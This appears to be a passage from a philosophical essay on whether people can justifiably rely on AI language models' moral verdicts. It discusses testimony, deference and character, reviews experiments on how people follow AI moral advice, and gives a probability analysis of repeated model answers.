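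On their view, people who seem to rely on a machine are really relying on someone who has vouched for it, such as a manufacturer or a regulator. Whoever vouches for it need not understand how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched the machine over time and found it reliable.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the third step to the fourth. A castaway who noticed that a parrot squawked before every storm would have a good reason to take shelter when it squawked, even though nobody had vouched for the parrot. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person can observe a machine's outputs, conclude that they track something, and form beliefs accordingly, but they hold her responsible for those beliefs. If the castaway can vouch for the parrot herself, though, the fourth step requires only that people have grounds for trusting a machine, which a reliabilist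 or an evidentialist could accept.

Other philosophers put less weight on responsibility. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that something is an authority because it is reliable and better placed to know, whether or not it has beliefs or intends to communicate. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat a model's factual answers as testimony, checking them where they can and trusting them more on some subjects than others. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends Freiman's view that AI testimony falls somewhere between human testimony and the output of an instrument.

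Calling a model's moral verdict testimony or a reading gives the woman little reason to believe it. If it is testimony, no speaker has taken responsibility for it, a lack that *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) also stresses. If it is a reading, she needs to know what it measures. The castaway can check a reading by waiting for the storm, but, as McGrath pointed out, the woman can't check the model's verdicts against right and wrong without using her own moral judgment. At best, the verdict probably indicates what the people who wrote the training text, or rated the answers, tend to say.

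She can also use the answer to find out what to check. If she reads in it that some shops make cashiers pay for missing money, she can ask the cashier whether this shop does, and decide for herself how much that matters. Her belief would then rest on the cashier's loss and not on trust in the model, so it wouldn't matter whether the point came from a person or a model.

### Google Morals

Relying on a model's moral judgments might be troubling even if the model were perfectly reliable. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as well as Google Maps gives directions. Relying on the moral app seems somehow wrong, though relying on the map seems fine, even if we assume that there are moral truths and that the app's answers are correct.

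Howell is concerned with *deference*, which means adopting and keeping a belief because someone else holds it. Some kinds seem worse than others. If the woman asks whether cashiers have to make up shortages, she defers only about a fact. If she asks a priest who shares her values how honesty weighs against the trouble of going back, she uses him as a sort of calculator for values she already has. The most troubling case would be if she asked whether honesty matters at all.

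One epistemic explanation of the worry is that moral experts are hard to identify and that people disagree about morality, which might defeat one's justification for believing anything one hears about it. Howell thinks this explanation must be incomplete. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet having to look that up seems worse than looking up a controversial question. The worry also remains even if everyone knows the app is reliable.

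Another explanation is that deference provides knowledge without understanding. According to Alison Hills, understanding why something is true consists of abilities such as explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. If the woman learns from the app only that she should return the ten pounds, she may not know what to do when a bank credits her account by mistake.

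Howell agrees that this matters but doubts that it is the whole problem. He imagines Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. Once Urkel learns from the app that causing needless pain is bad, he can explain and defend everything that follows. Ursula can't explain much, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Urkel has more understanding, yet Ursula seems the better person. Howell concludes that the problem with deference is one of character. A virtue combines beliefs with feelings, motives and intuitions, and an app supplies only the belief. Someone can learn from an expert that *Aida* is a great opera without wanting to hear it, and could likewise learn that suffering is bad without caring about it.

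Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, objects that people often form moral beliefs from gut feelings they can't explain, or from arguments that don't move them emotionally. These beliefs also fall short of the ideal, but we don't usually think it was inappropriate to form them that way. She instead attributes the problem to what a community expects of its adults. They are expected to help work out what is right, much as citizens are expected to take part in politics, so there is a presumption against leaving that work to someone else. Good reasons can override this presumption, such as when the stakes are high and another person is more likely to be right.

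If Howell or Fileva is right, the fault in deferring to a perfect app is mostly moral and doesn't make the resulting belief unjustified. The woman could be fully justified in believing that she acted wrongly and still lack something that a decent person would have. But unlike Google Morals, existing models have not been shown to be reliable about disputed cases, so anyone who simply defers to them has an epistemic problem, apart from any fault of character.

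### One reason among others

Some philosophers think a layperson who finds a real authority should set her own reasons aside entirely. They argue that if a doctor is right more often than she is, mixing her opinion with the doctor's will make her less accurate. Lange calls the equivalent view about machines *AI preemptionism* and rejects it, partly because a machine's output may not reflect everything the user knows, and she may assume that it does because the machine has a good record. He proposes that the user treat an AI's output as a *contributory reason*, which she adds to her own.

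On this account, a user should normally defer to an AI that qualifies as an authority. She should hold back or reconsider if the question lies outside the area where testers have validated the system, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has a reason that the system probably didn't consider.

Lange has fields such as medical imaging in mind and doesn't discuss ethics. He thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities even in those fields. In the case of the ten pounds, his first two conditions already count against deferring to a model, because no one has validated models on disputed moral questions and models reverse their verdicts. The last condition would count against it too if the woman remembered something she had left out of her message, such as the cashier saying it was her first day.

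The model's answer could still be some evidence. Suppose the woman is 80 percent confident that she did nothing wrong, but the model's answer is that she acted wrongly. Suppose also that the model is right about 60 percent of the time on such questions, both when the act was wrong and when it wasn't. If its mistakes are unrelated to hers, she should divide her odds of 4 to 1 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. This gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, which lowers her confidence to 73 percent. If she had discarded her own reasons and adopted the model's answer, she would be 60 percent confident that she *had* acted wrongly.

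### How people respond to a model's advice

People don't seem to weigh moral advice this carefully. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies in Britain that used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

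In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice before answering. GPT-4o had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that a philosopher with a PhD had written it. Selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish than generous advice did. The supposed author made no significant difference to their answers, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

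The second study tested whether people would be less likely to follow an adviser that had given them bad advice. The 490 participants first gave their own answers to a dilemma, then asked an "AdviceAI" about other problems. It gave half of them sensible advice and the rest nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants noticed the difference, rating the sensible version 38 and the nonsensical one −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. They all then saw normal advice about the original dilemma. Their answers moved by 18.5 points on average, and the researchers found no sign that the adviser's earlier advice affected how far participants followed it.

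In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels. The advice without reasons restated the dilemma after the recommendation, and it moved answers about 7 points toward the selfish option. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this and treat the result cautiously. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide separately for each response whether to defer, and follow a recommendation if nothing about it looks obviously wrong.

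That conclusion is plausible, but the third study doesn't show that reasons have no effect. Going by the published averages, advice with good reasons moved people by almost 10 points and advice without them by 7, and the study may have been too small to detect a difference of that size. The restated dilemma also mentioned the extra $100, which is the main reason for selling online. The recommendation may have led some participants to consider that reason for themselves, which wouldn't be deference.

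An experiment with ChatGPT shows how a model whose moral advice depends on the wording of a question could make its users' judgments depend on it too. In December 2022, ChatGPT gave opposite advice about sacrificing one person to save five when researchers asked the same question in different words. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, showed one of these answers to each of 1,269 people before asking whether it was right to push a stranger off a footbridge. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT and saw its argument, 70 percent approved of pushing him after reading advice in favor, and 27 percent after reading advice against. Without the argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. By the time they wrote the paper, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

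People do care about reasons when they choose an adviser. In Park, Varadarajan and colleagues' *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people compared three AI advisers on eight dilemmas. They most often wanted to consult the one that argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favor, choosing it 40 percent of the time. People can want an adviser with good reasons and still be swayed by one that gives none. Participants in the third British study also said that good reasons had made them rethink more, although their answers hadn't moved significantly further.

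### Asking once and asking in four wordings

Suppose the woman knows that verdicts on cases like hers often change when the question is reworded. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument needed the premise that people *ought* to know about framing effects, but the woman does know about them, so she has an undercutting defeater for any single answer. She asks the model once and gets the verdict that she acted wrongly. She then asks in four new wordings and gets the same verdict three times.

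How much this supports the verdict depends on why the answers agree. If the model favored one verdict on each case and gave it in three quarters of wordings, two wordings picked at random would get different verdicts 37.5 percent of the time. If the favored verdict were true in 70 percent of cases, a single answer would be true with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60 percent. The table compares such a model with friends who are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. It assumes that the woman starts out undecided.

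| Answers | Chance the majority is right: one model | Chance the majority is right: independent friends |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60% | 60% |
| Three of four agree | 66% | 69% |
| All four agree | 70% | 84% |
| 75 of 100 agree | 70% | Nearly 100% |

The first answer gives her a weak reason to think she acted wrongly, too weak to justify believing it outright. The three-to-one split makes the reason slightly stronger. After that, more answers from the model hardly help, because they can only show which answer it gives most often, and that answer is wrong in 30 percent of cases. Asking more friends would keep helping, because each has a separate chance of being right.

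The same weights produce all four answers, so the answers are not independent evidence. Whatever the model learned from its training text and fine-tuning affects each of them. Wittgenstein joked about a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. A second company's model would be a more independent check, but it would have been trained on many of the same sources.

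The 70 percent figure is also invented, and nobody knows the real one for disputed cases. If the verdict the model tends to give were correct only half the time, every figure in its column would be 50 percent. Four answers also don't reliably show that the model tends toward either verdict. A model that chose each verdict by tossing a coin would produce a three-to-one split, in one direction or the other, half the time.

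The answer that disagreed may be more useful than the three that agreed. If the woman wrote that version as the cashier, the model may have favored whoever was asking. If the answer mentions that the shop is a long bus ride away, a detail she left out of the other versions, then the four messages did not describe the same case and the model may have been right to change its verdict. If she can find no relevant difference, she has learned that the model can change its verdict on her own case for no good reason, which is a stronger reason for caution than a general statistic about how often models change their verdicts.

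She can also act without deciding what to believe. Howell distinguishes believing something on another person's word from merely acting as if it were true, as he does with his wife's advice on which shirt looks best. He is less comfortable doing this in ethics than with clothes. But if there is a fair chance that she owes the shop ten pounds, and she will be passing it tomorrow anyway, that chance may be reason enough to give the money back.
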